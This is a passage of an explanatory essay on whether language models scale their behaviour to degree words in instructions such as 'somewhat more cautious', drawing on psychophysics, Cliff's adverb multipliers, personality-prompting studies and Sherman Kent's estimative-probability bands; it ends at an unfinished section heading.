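# Do graded verbal instructions produce proportionate changes in model behaviour?

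## What a graded instruction asks for and how the response is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take instructions in ordinary language. A graded instruction names a quality and an amount of it, such as "slightly more formal" or "much less confident". The word that gives the amount is called a degree modifier. Modifiers that strengthen, such as "very", are boosters, and modifiers that weaken, such as "slightly", are downtoners. Few experiments have directly tested whether models respond to these words by the right amount, and most of those date from 2025 and 2026. Psychologists have studied nearly the same question in people for most of a century.

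Suppose a bank runs a customer assistant on one of these models. The bank is the operator, meaning that it deploys the model and writes its standing instructions. After a complaint, it adds the line "be somewhat more cautious". Before the line goes live, the bank will want to know what it changes. The assistant may refuse a few more requests, hedge its answers, ask for confirmation before it moves money, or do all three. If customers then find it timid and the bank replaces "somewhat" with "slightly", does the assistant return partly to its earlier behaviour, return to it fully, or stay as it is?

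The bank could set any of four requirements for the assistant, each stricter than the last. The weakest is right direction, which requires the assistant to be more cautious with the instruction than without it. Monotonic order requires that a stronger degree word never produce less caution, so "much more cautious" must produce at least as much caution as "somewhat more cautious", though the two may produce the same amount. Proportionate size requires each change to match the degree the bank asked for, by a standard that someone has to supply. Consistency requires each word to have the same effect across runs and situations, whether the customer asks about a lost card or a mortgage.

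The difference between the direction and the size of a change is easiest to see when the output is a number. In *ColorRef*, Loyola, Hoyos-Idrobo and colleagues (2026) gave models a starting colour and a request such as "make it somewhat more red", and recorded the colour they returned. A model can move the colour in the right direction, and make larger changes for stronger phrases, yet still leave the colour further from the target than it started. If the target is a distance $v$ away and the model moves a distance $u$ towards it, the remaining error is $|v-u|$, which is larger than $v$ when $u$ is more than $2v$. For example, if the target is six units away, a step of thirteen leaves the colour seven units past it. An assistant that used to share account details a little too freely, and now refuses to give the branch's opening hours, has overshot in the same way.

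Checking whether a model responds consistently to a word takes repeated runs, because a difference between single runs of two words could be due to chance. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to raise one item in a budget of working time by various degrees. Tabach ran each prompt thirty times in fresh sessions. The study tested the whole set of prompts at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is) and most of the set from ten different starting allocations.

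### Order, intervals and ratios

The scale used to measure a result determines which of the four demands it can settle. The usual classification of scales comes from Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. His example is the hardness of minerals, which could be relabelled with any other rising series of numbers. On an interval scale, equal differences are equal, but the zero is a convention, as with Celsius, so 20 degrees is not twice 10. A ratio scale, such as length or weight, has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. Statisticians, including Velleman and Wilkinson in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, have criticized how people use this typology, but the argument here needs only the distinction between order and amount.

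Suppose that "slightly", "somewhat" and "much" more cautious raise some measure of caution by 2, 3 and 30 units. Researchers commonly summarise such results with the Spearman correlation, which throws away the sizes and compares two rankings. With $n$ words, and $d$ the gap between a word's rank in the instructions and its rank in the responses,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Here every $d$ is zero, so $\rho$ is 1, a perfect score. Changes of 2, 16 and 30 would also score 1, as would changes of 2, 3 and 4. The coefficient can therefore be the same whether the behaviour changes steadily or jumps suddenly at "much".

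Rank correlation also barely penalises ties. If the weakest four of ten words produce exactly the same behaviour, and each of the other six produces a stronger response than the word before it, the correlation is still 0.97 when the tied words share their average rank. A reader would be unlikely to guess from that figure that four of the words are interchangeable. With only three words, the coefficient is instead too sensitive to small changes, and swapping the responses to "slightly" and "somewhat" drops it from 1 to 0.5. Tabach uses it appropriately, to check whether stronger words tend to give larger numbers, and reports the actual outputs beside it. Stevens thought even this use needed justifying, because the calculation treats neighbouring ranks as equally far apart.

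A refusal rate has a true zero, but whether its steps are equal still depends on the unit. If the three words bring refusals on a set of borderline requests to 1, 10 and 50 per cent, the steps between them are 9 and 40 percentage points, so the second is more than four times the first. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of refusals divided by acceptances, a common way to handle rates that cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent), the steps are 2.4 and 2.2, which are nearly equal. Because the same refusal rates can give even or uneven steps, a claim that a model takes "equal steps" is meaningful only if the experimenter names the unit.

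### What counts as proportionate

There are three standards in circulation, and they can disagree about the same model.

One way to measure the response is to compare it with the change the requester intended. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite texts, and scored each text from 0 to 1 on qualities such as formality and reading difficulty. They chose the intended change first and then worded the instruction to match. A change smaller than 0.2 became "slightly", one larger than 0.5 became "much", and anything between got no modifier. They could then measure how far a rewrite fell short of or overshot the intended change (step error), and whether it altered a quality the instruction hadn't mentioned (a side effect). The method's weakness is that the researchers chose the cut-offs themselves. They concede that some of the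 measured error is to be expected, because a model may interpret "slightly" differently, and they scored the results in the same coarse bins to avoid penalising models for ambiguous prompts.

A model's response can also be compared with what people do with the same words. This standard suits a bank whose staff write the instructions and whose customers are affected by them, but it is expensive because it requires human data on the same words in the same task. Tabach ranked the ten words without such data, loosely following a standard grammar of English whose lists include only three of them, and planned to survey human readers later. Careful measurements of one model can't replace human data. Loyola and colleagues measured how far each of their phrases typically moved a given model, and they state explicitly that the results describe that model under that prompt, not what the phrases mean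 to people.

The last standard is a fixed ratio between steps, laid down in advance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, used the simplest version, in which all steps are equal. They set ten degrees, numbered 0 to 9, for qualities such as anger and formality. The ideal intensity at degree $c$ was

$$r^*_c = R_{\min} + \frac{c}{9}\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min}),$$

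a straight line from the weakest intensity they wanted to the strongest, and a model lost marks for its distance from that line. They also recorded how much the intensity varied between questions at the same degree, which is a measure of consistency. Somebody else might prefer that each word double the effect of the one below. Norman Cliff's rule of 1959, on which an adverb multiplies the strength of its adjective by a stable factor, would supply ratios taken from people's own judgements.

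The changes of 2, 3 and 30 fail Zhou's straight-line standard badly. Nobody can know whether they also fail the human standard without asking people. They could still be exactly what the requester intended, if the bank reserves "much more cautious" for a day when fraudsters are emptying accounts and it wants nearly everything to stop.

Researchers often don't state the standard they are using. A paper may call a model's response to graded words compressed or exaggerated without saying what spacing would have been correct. The reader then has to work out whether the objection is to the order of the responses, the size of the changes, or a mismatch between the model's behaviour and the author's own sense of what the words mean.

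### How psychologists measure strength

Psychophysics is the study of how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of the physical stimulus that causes it. Its methods differ mainly in what the subject is given and how the subject responds. In magnitude estimation, the experimenter plays a reference tone and assigns its loudness a number, such as 100. The subject then numbers other tones in proportion, giving 200 to a tone that sounds twice as loud and 50 to one that sounds half as loud. In magnitude production, the experimenter supplies a number and the subject adjusts a tone until it sounds that many times as loud as the reference. In category rating, the subject rates each stimulus on a short fixed scale, such as 1 to 9 with a label on each end. In paired comparison, the subject says only which of two stimuli is stronger, and the experimenter works out a scale from many such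 choices.

From magnitude estimates Stevens drew his power law,

$$\psi(I) = k\,I^{\alpha},$$

where $I$ is the physical intensity, $\psi$ the strength of the sensation, $k$ a constant that depends on the units, and $\alpha$ an exponent particular to each kind of stimulus. The idea behind it, in his words, is that "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios", as Stevens found for brightness, loudness, heaviness and the like. The formula delivers this at once, since doubling $I$ multiplies $\psi$ by $2^{\alpha}$ whatever the starting point. Taking logarithms gives $\ln\psi = \ln k + \alpha\ln I$, a straight line whose slope is the exponent, and that is how experimenters estimate it.

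Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents* gives an exponent of about 0.33 for the brightness of a patch of light in the dark, so doubling the light makes it look only 1.26 times as bright. For the length of a line the exponent is 1, and a line of double length looks twice as long. Magnitude production runs the brightness curve backwards: a subject who wants to make the patch look twice as bright has to raise the light by a factor of $2^{1/0.33}$, or about eight. Someone who watched only the light meter would think the subject had far overshot. A large physical change can be a modest perceived one, which is another reason not to be quick to call 2, 3 and 30 disproportionate.

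Yang and Chen (2026), in *A Stevens's Power Law Check-up*, gave the estimation task to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, asking it to assign a number to one picture and then a number on the same scale to a second. For length, area and angle the fitted exponents lay between 0.985 and 1.001, so the numbers grew almost exactly in proportion to what was drawn. For the lightness of a grey square the exponent was about 0.88. On three colour scales it was negative, apparently because the model based its numbers on hue or grey level rather than on the colour's position on the experimenters' scale. The study was a pilot with 48 trials for each kind of picture. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, a 2026 study of ten models, includes ratings of how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums from £0.20 to £12. For the nine models with post-training, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37, much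 lower than those for length, area and angle. At 0.03, roughly the upper limit for GPT-4o mini, a sixtyfold increase in the sum raises the rating by about 13 per cent.

In all these tasks the model receives an intensity and returns a number. With the bank's instruction, the operator supplies the degree and the model has to produce behaviour of matching strength. Psychologists call this magnitude production, though they would ask for "twice" as much where the bank asks for "somewhat" more. Doing well at estimation is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow graded instructions. Even in people the two methods give different results, and production usually gives the steeper curve.

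The assistant also works under worse conditions than the laboratory subject, who hears the standard tone and the adjustable tone side by side and turns the level up and down until satisfied. The assistant writes its reply once, and unless the prompt includes a sample of its earlier behaviour, it has no standard to compare with. If told to be "more cautious", it must decide for itself what level of caution to start from.

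Caution, unlike loudness, has no physical unit such as the decibel, but replies can be compared in pairs. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, look at two replies at a time and pick the angrier, or the more formal. They turned thousands of these choices into scores by the Elo method, which chess federations use to rank players. If one reply leads another by 100 points, GPT-4 is expected to pick it as the more intense about 64 per cent of the time. On their anger scale, "I respect your opinion" scores about 1289 and "I won't tolerate this madness!" about 2134. They checked GPT-4's judgements against human annotators, whose choices followed the predicted percentages closely. Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so the scale is at best an interval scale. It can show that two steps are equal, but not that one reply is twice as angry as another. They measured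 conciseness by counting words.

Asking the assistant how cautious it has become is a poor way to measure its response. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models prompted to adopt a personality trait with the same models at their defaults. The trait showed up clearly in the models' answers to questionnaires about themselves, but not reliably in tasks that measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or risk-taking. This suggests that if a model rates itself two points more cautious after the bank adds its new line, the rating is weak evidence of how it will handle the next transfer.

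### Whether people's own ratios behave as ratios

Before judging models by the human standard, it helps to know how well people meet it. Stevens assumed, largely without testing, that people told to judge ratios do so, and that the "two" and "three" in the instructions work as the numbers two and three. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens turned these assumptions into testable conditions. Commutativity holds if a subject who makes a tone twice as loud, and then makes the result three times as loud, ends at the same level as when tripling first and then doubling. Multiplicativity holds if either sequence ends at the level the subject would choose for "six times as loud". Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) explain what each result justifies in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*. Responses in the right order establish only an ordinal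 scale. Commutativity points to an underlying ratio scale, but the number words can be taken at face value only if multiplicativity holds too.

In a Regensburg experiment published in 2000, ten listeners adjusted a tone until it sounded two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a standard, then doubled or tripled some of their own settings. Their settings were precise and consistent from day to day. Commutativity, meaning that the order of two adjustments does not affect the result, held in 17 of 19 tests. Multiplicativity, meaning for example that doubling and then tripling gives the same level as "six times as loud", failed in 16 of those 17. Doubling and then tripling typically gave a level about 5 decibels above the one for "six times as loud", and also above the one for "seven times as loud".

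Later work on brightness, duration, pitch and circle size mostly reproduced the pattern, as Ellermeier and Kattner (2026) recount in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*. The pattern is less reliable when a task crosses from one sense to another. In the 2021 study, twenty people followed instructions such as "make the sound three times as loud as the light is bright". Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests, compared with about four expected by chance, and multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40. The single sixfold request tended to give the larger setting, the reverse of the result with the Regensburg listeners. In the 2026 study, with thirteen people, commutativity failed in 2 of 26 tests within a single sense and in 9 of 26 across senses. Ellermeier and Kattner suspect that people judge "three times" from an internal reference point that shifts with the task.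 The evidence for commutativity also consists largely of failures to find a violation, and many of their Bayesian tests, which weigh a match against a mismatch, were inconclusive.

Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978), in *Nonmetric tests of ratio vs. subtractive theories of stimulus comparison*, are more sceptical, and they studied a quality closer to caution than a tone is. They had 23 students compare the likeableness of people described by single adjectives, such as "sincere" or "mean". The students judged how many times as likeable one person was as the other in one task, and how large the difference was in another. Real ratios and differences put pairs in different orders. For example, 7/5 is smaller than 2/1, but 7 − 5 is larger than 2 − 1. The students' two sets of judgements, however, ranked the pairs in nearly the same order. Taken literally, their ratio judgements imply that "sincere" is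 further from "excited" (a gap of 1.22) than "thrifty" is from "mean" (1.04), but most of the students said the opposite.

People seemed to perform the same operation whether they were asked for a ratio or a difference. To find out which operation it was, Hagerty and Birnbaum also had the students compare pairs of pairs. When asked for the ratio between two differences in likeableness, the students gave answers that behaved as ratios, but when asked for the difference between two ratios, they gave differences between differences. Subtraction explains all six tasks with a single set of values for the adjectives, and no equally simple theory based on division does. Hagerty and Birnbaum interpret this to mean that likeableness has no zero point. It is like position on a map, where people can compare two distances but can't say how many times as far east Philadelphia is as Denver.

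Ellermeier and colleagues do not accept that this settles the matter for loudness. On Narens's analysis, if people cannot tell ratio instructions from difference instructions, their number words are not literal, but the underlying scale may still be a ratio scale. That is a fair reply for sounds, because silence is a plausible zero. Caution seems more like likeableness, because it is hard to say what an assistant with no caution would be. If caution has no zero, "twice as cautious" has no exact meaning for a person or a model to get right.

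Human judgements also depend on what came before them. Foley, Cross and O'Reilly (1990), in *Pervasiveness and magnitude of context effects*, had students assign numbers to the areas of triangles and told them to judge each triangle on its own. In the second experiment, students who began with the small triangles rated the same triangles about two and a half times as large as students who began with the big ones did. A model that interprets "somewhat" differently depending on the conversation would therefore be inconsistent in a way that people are too.

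Both tests are easy to turn into instructions. An experimenter measures the caution of a reply, asks for a version twice as cautious, then gives that version to a fresh session and asks for one three times as cautious. The experimenter repeats this in the opposite order, and separately asks for a version of the original reply that is "six times as cautious". The second request goes to a fresh session because a model that can see the first may simply multiply the two numbers. Three imaginary assistants, each starting at 10 units of caution, illustrate what the results would reveal.

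| How the assistant treats the request | Double, then triple | Triple, then double | Six times at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies its current caution by the number | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Adds 2 units for each unit of the number | 20 | 20 | 22 |
| Goes to a set level, 10 units for each unit of the number | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The assistant that adds passes the commutativity test but fails the multiplicativity test, much as people do, so passing the first test alone doesn't prove that an assistant multiplies. The assistant that goes to a set level fails when the order of the instructions changes, because it treats "three times as cautious" as a fixed level of caution regardless of where it started. A test that used only single requests from one starting point would have given it a perfect score.

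Testing commutativity doesn't require assigning numbers to the words. "Slightly more cautious" followed by "much more cautious" should produce the same final behaviour as the reverse order, provided neither sequence reaches a ceiling such as refusing everything. Testing multiplicativity does require a claim about how the words add up, for instance that two uses of "slightly" equal one "somewhat", and researchers would first have to get that claim from people. Tabach and Chang and colleagues gave their models one graded instruction at a time, so their results don't test either property.

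## The view that words of degree have stable strengths that models follow

Under Cliff's rule, each adverb multiplies its adjective by a stable factor, which makes it possible to test whether degree words combine like numbers. The most optimistic view of graded instructions extends this rule to language models. If people share these factors, a model that has learned English from text people wrote should also have learned roughly how much "slightly" ought to change its behaviour. The evidence about people is fairly good, though messier than the rule suggests, and there is less evidence about models.

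### Cliff's rule

Cliff (1959), in *Adverbs as Multipliers*, had students rate adjectives such as "good" and "bad", alone and after each of nine adverbs, on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Let $x_j$ be the rating of an adjective alone, $x_{ij}$ its rating after adverb $i$, and $k$ the neutral point, where a word is neither favourable nor unfavourable. The rule can then be written

$$x_{ij} - k = c_i\,(x_j - k),$$

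where $c_i$ is the adverb's multiplier. Cliff's estimates were about 0.54 for "slightly", 0.66 for "somewhat", 1.25 for "very" and 1.45 for "extremely". An adjective with no adverb has a multiplier of 1.

If "pleasant" sits 2 units above neutral, "slightly pleasant" should sit 1.1 units above it and "extremely pleasant" 2.9. If "nasty" sits 3 units below neutral, "slightly nasty" should sit 1.6 units below it and "extremely nasty" about 4.4. In both cases the "extremely" phrase is 2.7 times as far from neutral as the "slightly" phrase, and the rule predicts the same ratio for every other adjective. On a graph of modified against unmodified ratings, each adverb gives a straight line, and all the lines cross at the neutral point.

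Caution has no obvious zero, but Cliff's rule only needs a neutral point between two opposites. An assistant that is neither cautious nor reckless is easier to picture than one with no caution at all.

Cliff tested phrases such as "somewhat good", but a bank that tells its assistant to be "somewhat more cautious" is using a comparative. Extending his rule to comparatives means assuming that the adverb multiplies the size of the change. If "more cautious" adds ten refusals per hundred requests, for example, "slightly more cautious" should add five or six. That assumption seems reasonable, but Cliff did not test it, and "very" cannot be used directly before "more".

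The rule's usefulness is also limited by how Cliff decided which words it covers. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), he had tested the idea on another researcher's data, which supported it. If the rule held for enough words, he planned to define the class as the words that obeyed it. This is a sensible way to look for a natural class of words, but it means that an adverb that breaks the rule is excluded from the class and never counts as a counterexample. How useful the rule is to an operator therefore depends on how many everyday degree words belong to the class.

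### Which words might have a multiplier

Grammarians sort degree modifiers by meaning. In *The semantics and probabilistic pragmatics of deadjectival intensifiers*, Nouwen (2024) compares nine classifications published between 1901 and 1998. Their labels vary, but their divisions are very similar. The version below follows the one in Bostan and Klinger (2019), *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis*. It divides strengthening words into maximizers and, in a narrower sense of the term, boosters.

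| Class | Examples | Degree expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizers | completely, totally | the top of the scale |
| Boosters | very, really | high |
| Approximators | almost, nearly | just short of the top |
| Compromisers | fairly, pretty | moderate |
| Diminishers | slightly, a bit | low |
| Minimizers | hardly, barely | next to none |

Multiplication suits some of these classes better than others. Nouwen points out that a rod can be completely straight but not completely wide, because only straightness has a maximum. "Almost" also needs a maximum, while "a bit" needs a minimum, so a rod can be a bit bent but hardly a bit straight. "Extremely" and "pretty" go with all three adjectives. No single multiplier can express "completely", since the factor needed to reach the top of a scale depends on how far from the top the adjective already is. An operator who writes "be completely cautious"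 has named the end point of caution, if it has one, and a model could reasonably take that to mean refusing everything.

Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, propose that an intensifier's strength comes from what listeners infer, and that the word itself adds nothing to the literal meaning. A listener who hears a long or rare intensifier, when "expensive" alone would have done, infers that the speaker had something extreme to convey. They asked people to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described with forty intensifiers, from "very expensive" to "surpassingly expensive". People guessed higher prices for longer and rarer words, with each extra syllable adding about 9 per cent on average. However, length and rarity explained only 1.5 per cent of the total variation in guesses. Most of the variation came from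 differences between the objects and between the people.

Nouwen doubts that utterance cost fully explains the strength of these words. High-degree adverbs in English tend to come from words for bad things ("terribly", "horribly") and moderate ones from words for good things ("pretty", "fairly"), a pattern that cost alone doesn't easily explain. The dispute matters less to the optimistic view than it might seem, because the strength of "extremely" shows up in how people write whether it comes from the word's history or its rarity, and a model trained on that writing has a chance to learn it.

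### Measured strengths for frequency and amount

Bass, Cascio and O'Connor, in *Magnitude Estimations of Expressions of Frequency and Amount* (1974), had people assign numbers to 39 expressions of frequency and 44 of amount. Phalen, Yadrick and Albert reprint the values in *Validation of a Procedure for Clustering Expressions of Frequency and Amount*. "Always" scored 58.0, "often" 37.6, "sometimes" 19.4, "rarely" 4.6 and "never" 0.1. Among the expressions of amount, "much" scored 35.1, "somewhat" 11.8 and "a slight amount" 5.1.

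These values allow a rough check on Cliff's multiplier for "very". Measured from zero, "very" multiplies "often" by 1.13 and "frequently" by 1.11. Cliff's rule measures from a neutral point, though, and if "sometimes" is neutral the factors become 1.26 and 1.24. These are close to his 1.25, even though the words and rating method were different. But "sometimes" was chosen as the neutral point after the numbers were known, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the rule. The fit is worse below neutral, where the factor is 1.11 for "rarely" and 1.15 for "infrequently", perhaps because there is little room above "never". With words of probability, "very" seems to roughly halve the distance to the nearer end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 per cent, "very likely" means about 85.

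Other comparisons show less agreement. "Somewhat" is about 1.2 times as strong as "slightly" by Cliff's multipliers, but 2.3 times as strong as "a slight amount" by Bass and colleagues' values. The phrases are not identical, but a researcher who wanted a human standard for the bank's two instructions would get very different targets from the two sources. "Quite often" scored a little below "often", whereas Cliff's students gave "quite" a multiplier just above 1. "Seldom" scored 0.33, far below "very seldom" at 4.72, a value that Phalen and colleagues call out of place.

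The ordering and spacing seem to be similar across groups of people. A 1993 replication with US Air Force trainees, who were quite unlike the original raters, gave similar values. The same research group then picked nine expressions of amount at roughly equal intervals. In occupational surveys, these gave more reliable and valid answers than the traditional nine-point scale.

However, people treat some of the expressions as having the same meaning. Phalen and colleagues gave 42 scientists and clerical workers the ordered list of 39 frequency expressions and had them mark where the meaning changed. The expressions fell into about eight groups, one of which held "rarely", "hardly ever", "very rarely" and "almost never". A model that behaves identically for "rarely" and "very rarely" may therefore be following ordinary usage.

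The evidence is less clear on how far the strengths hold when the setting changes. In *CATEGORY SCALES*, a study in which people described electric shocks, six intensity words kept roughly the same spacing when the other words on the list changed. The spacing was uneven, unlike that of the integers 1 to 7, and it changed when people placed the words along a line instead. Bostan and Klinger had people compare 266 phrases such as "so happy" and "not surprised", either alone or inside the tweets where they occurred, and found that the ratings depended little on context. But the gap between "so" and "kinda" was 0.20 points for "happy" and 0.12 for "scared", on a scale from −1 to 1, perhaps because "scared" was nearer the top of the scale.

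### Personality by degrees

The most extensive support from models comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They prompted models to show nine levels, from extremely low through neutral to extremely high, of the Big Five, the standard set of personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). To set the level, they combined qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" with 104 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of these traits, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. Each prompt also included one of fifty short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes", so that the results would not depend on a single persona. The model then rated statements from a 300-item personality questionnaire, seeing each item separately.

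In eleven of the twelve models, the average rank correlation between the requested level and the questionnaire score was at least 0.80. That figure sounds like strong evidence that models respond to degree words, but it is weaker than it looks, because the prompts changed the adjective as well as the adverb. Imagine a model that ignores every degree word and notices only whether the adjective is low, neutral or high. It gives one score to the four low levels, a middle score to the neutral one and a high score to the other four. With tied ranks averaged, its Spearman correlation is

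$$\rho = \frac{50}{\sqrt{60 \times 50}} \approx 0.91.$$

Random variation in the answers would lower this figure, quite possibly into the range that Serapio-García and colleagues observed. Calculating the correlation over only the four levels on one side of neutral would isolate the effect of the degree words. The same check would be useful for any rank correlation for humour, formality or stated confidence whose levels run between opposites. The evidence is better for at least one model, a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-PaLM, whose scores rose steadily from level to level.

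The distance between the extremes varied a great deal between models. The questionnaire runs from 1 to 5, so the largest possible shift in the median score is 4. The average shift was 3.67 for the largest version of Flan-PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, and 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. The same instructions produced nearly five times as large a change in one model as in the other. A defender of the view could plausibly reply that the small models are bad at the task, since the larger models generally did better. Even so, knowing a word's strength in English isn't enough to predict how a given model will respond to it.

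These two measures, a rank correlation and a range, also can't test Cliff's multipliers, because neither shows whether the scores match the values the multipliers predict. For example, if "extremely talkative" puts the score 1.8 points above the midpoint, the predicted scores are about 1.25 points above it for plain "talkative" and about 0.67 for "slightly talkative".

The effect of a degree word also depended on the rest of the prompt. When the prompts set only agreeableness, the smallest Flan-PaLM's median agreeableness score rose from 2.37 at "extremely low" to 4.12 at "extremely high". When they set all five traits at once, with the same words for agreeableness, it rose only from 2.88 to 3.52. Control was weaker for every model in this harder task, although OpenAI's GPT-4o and the largest Flan-PaLM still shifted each trait by at least 2.5 points on average. When the prompts set a single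 trait, the other traits stayed fairly stable, and conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most.

### What the questionnaire scores mean

A model that scores high on extraversion has at least recognised which answers an extravert would give. That takes some understanding of the prompt, but the test makes it rather easy. One of the study's questionnaires includes the item "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and a prompt describing an extremely talkative person nearly gives away the answer. Serapio-García and colleagues also took their qualifiers from the kind of wording that questionnaires use in their answer options, and matching "extremely" to "strongly agree" is very different from holding a conversation as an extremely talkative person would. They read each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the available options, which makes the result reproducible but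 does not test what the model writes.

They saw this problem and ran a further test. The largest model from each of four families wrote social media posts under the same prompts, and the posts were scored by an independent tool that estimates personality from text. The average rank correlation between the requested level and the tool's score ranged from 0.68 for Flan-PaLM to 0.82 for GPT-4o. The weakest single result was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM. Questionnaire scores also correlated with the tool's scores, at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

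This makes it hard to dismiss the effect as an artefact of the questionnaire. But the models were still playing a character when they wrote the posts, and the levels still run between opposite adjectives. Some of the content also looks stereotyped. For example, posts written at extremely low openness expressed conservative political views. A bank needs to know what the assistant will do with a customer's money, and *The Personality Illusion* gives reason to doubt that prompted traits extend to that kind of behaviour. The models, which run from Flan-PaLM to GPT-4o, are also at least two years old. If the trend with size continues, newer ones should cover a wider range, but the steps within that range could still be the wrong size.

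### Human ratings that do not fit

Some evidence for stable strengths comes from people's ratings of words. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how positive or negative people found 3,207 words and phrases. Raters saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score was the percentage of times they picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. The aggregate ranking was very reliable, with a correlation of 0.98 between two halves of the raters. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that the smallest difference people could reliably perceive was about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1.

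Degree adverbs changed the scores of positive words by an average of 0.20, up or down, and those of negative words by 0.17. For roughly a third of the phrases, the change was too small to perceive. Negators such as "not" and "never" lowered the scores of positive words by 0.93.

These small effects are consistent with Cliff's multipliers. For a word that scores 0.5, the multipliers predict a shift of 0.13 for "very" and about 0.23 for both "slightly" and "extremely", and the observed average falls between these values. The scoring method probably also makes the effects look smaller than they are, because the score of a word that already wins most of its comparisons cannot rise much.

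The inconsistency is a harder problem for this view. "Certainly" made "important" more positive by 0.21 but "hope" less positive by 0.31. Cliff could fairly have replied that "certainly" expresses confidence and was never one of his multipliers. But "highly" was the only intensifier that raised positive words both consistently and by a significant amount. Even "very", a central example of a multiplying adverb, did not. "Less" acted almost like a negator, lowering positive words by 0.84. If models have learned that pattern, they could interpret "be less cautious" as closer to "don't be cautious" than an operator would expect. The survey *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), published more than sixty years after Cliff's paper, still listed how degree adverbs rank by effect, and which contexts change that effect, as unexplored questions.

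Negation seems to follow a different rule. When people order words such as "possible" and "probable" by how strongly they qualify a claim, negating the words moves them along the scale but preserves their order. "Improbable" implies a greater chance than "impossible", just as "probable" implies a greater chance than "possible". Multiplying by a negative number would reverse the order, so subtraction describes the shift better. But subtracting a fixed amount doesn't work for sentiment either. "Easy", "good" and "better" have similar scores, yet Kiritchenko and Mohammad's raters put "never easy" at −0.11, "never good" at −0.54 and "never better" at +0.67. Even if negators fall outside the class of words Cliff described, operators use them in ordinary instructions such as "Don't be too cautious", and a list of multipliers gives no way to work out how strong that instruction is.

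Wright, Gaskell and O'Muircheartaigh (1995), in *Testing the multiplicative hypothesis of intensifiers*, tested the rule directly by having each person respond to several intensifiers, and the effects did not fit multiplication. They also noted that intensifiers often have little impact when each person sees only one version of a phrase. Nouwen, in *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification*, calls this a somewhat surprising finding across several studies. It suggests that the strength of "very" may come partly from comparison with the other words people see. An assistant told to "be somewhat more cautious" is like the person who sees only one version, since the prompt contains no "slightly" or "much" for comparison.

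The personality experiments are a partial reply, because each prompt contained only one level and the models still responded strongly. But the prompts that differed most in degree also had opposite adjectives, so some of that response would have occurred without any degree words. A cleaner test would keep the adjective fixed, change only the adverb, and run each version in a fresh session.

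## The view that words of degree give an order but no fixed amount

Someone can accept that "much" is stronger than "somewhat" and still doubt that either word stands for a fixed amount. On this view, a graded instruction gives a direction and a rank, but the amount depends on who reads it and in what situation. The best evidence comes from estimative language, which is words for how probable something is, such as "likely" or "almost certain". If words of degree had fixed amounts, probability should be an easy place to find them, because it has an agreed unit and two fixed ends. Researchers can ask people what number they have in mind for "likely", but they can't do the same for a word about caution. If even probability words don't have fixed amounts, the words of degree in instructions to the bank's assistant are unlikely to have them.

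### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that they should consider an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a co-founder of the CIA office that produced such estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

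Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first gave each of eleven phrases its own odds, but decided that their evidence couldn't justify such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them anyway. They then started from the numbers and defined five bands. "Almost certain" meant 93 per cent, give or take 6, "probable" meant 75, give or take 12, and "probably not" meant 30, give or take 10. "Possible" got no number, and Kent banned adding any modifier to it, which ruled out "serious possibility". The bands leave gaps (a 15 per cent chance has no word), and even Kent did not stick to them exactly. A note to readers beside the table puts "unlikely", a listed synonym of "probably not", at about 25 per cent rather than 30.

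The table never became official. Some of Kent's colleagues objected that it gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers take in only the general feel of a sentence, however exact the writer has been, and Kent admitted that this was true. Other offices had their own scales. Photo-interpreters put the same words in the same order as Kent but one place higher, using "possible" roughly where he used "probable", and "probable" where he used "almost certain".

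David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about 41 such expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of respondents gave odds within 10 points of the most common answer. Sixteen expressions met this threshold, including "probably" and "unlikely". "Serious possibility" did not, and the analysts' answers for it clustered around two values. Respondents rejected some words, including "somewhat", as indefinable. They also had trouble with words of quantity. Nearly half refused to give any range for "considerable", and the most common range for "many" was 10 to 1,000.

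### How far people agree

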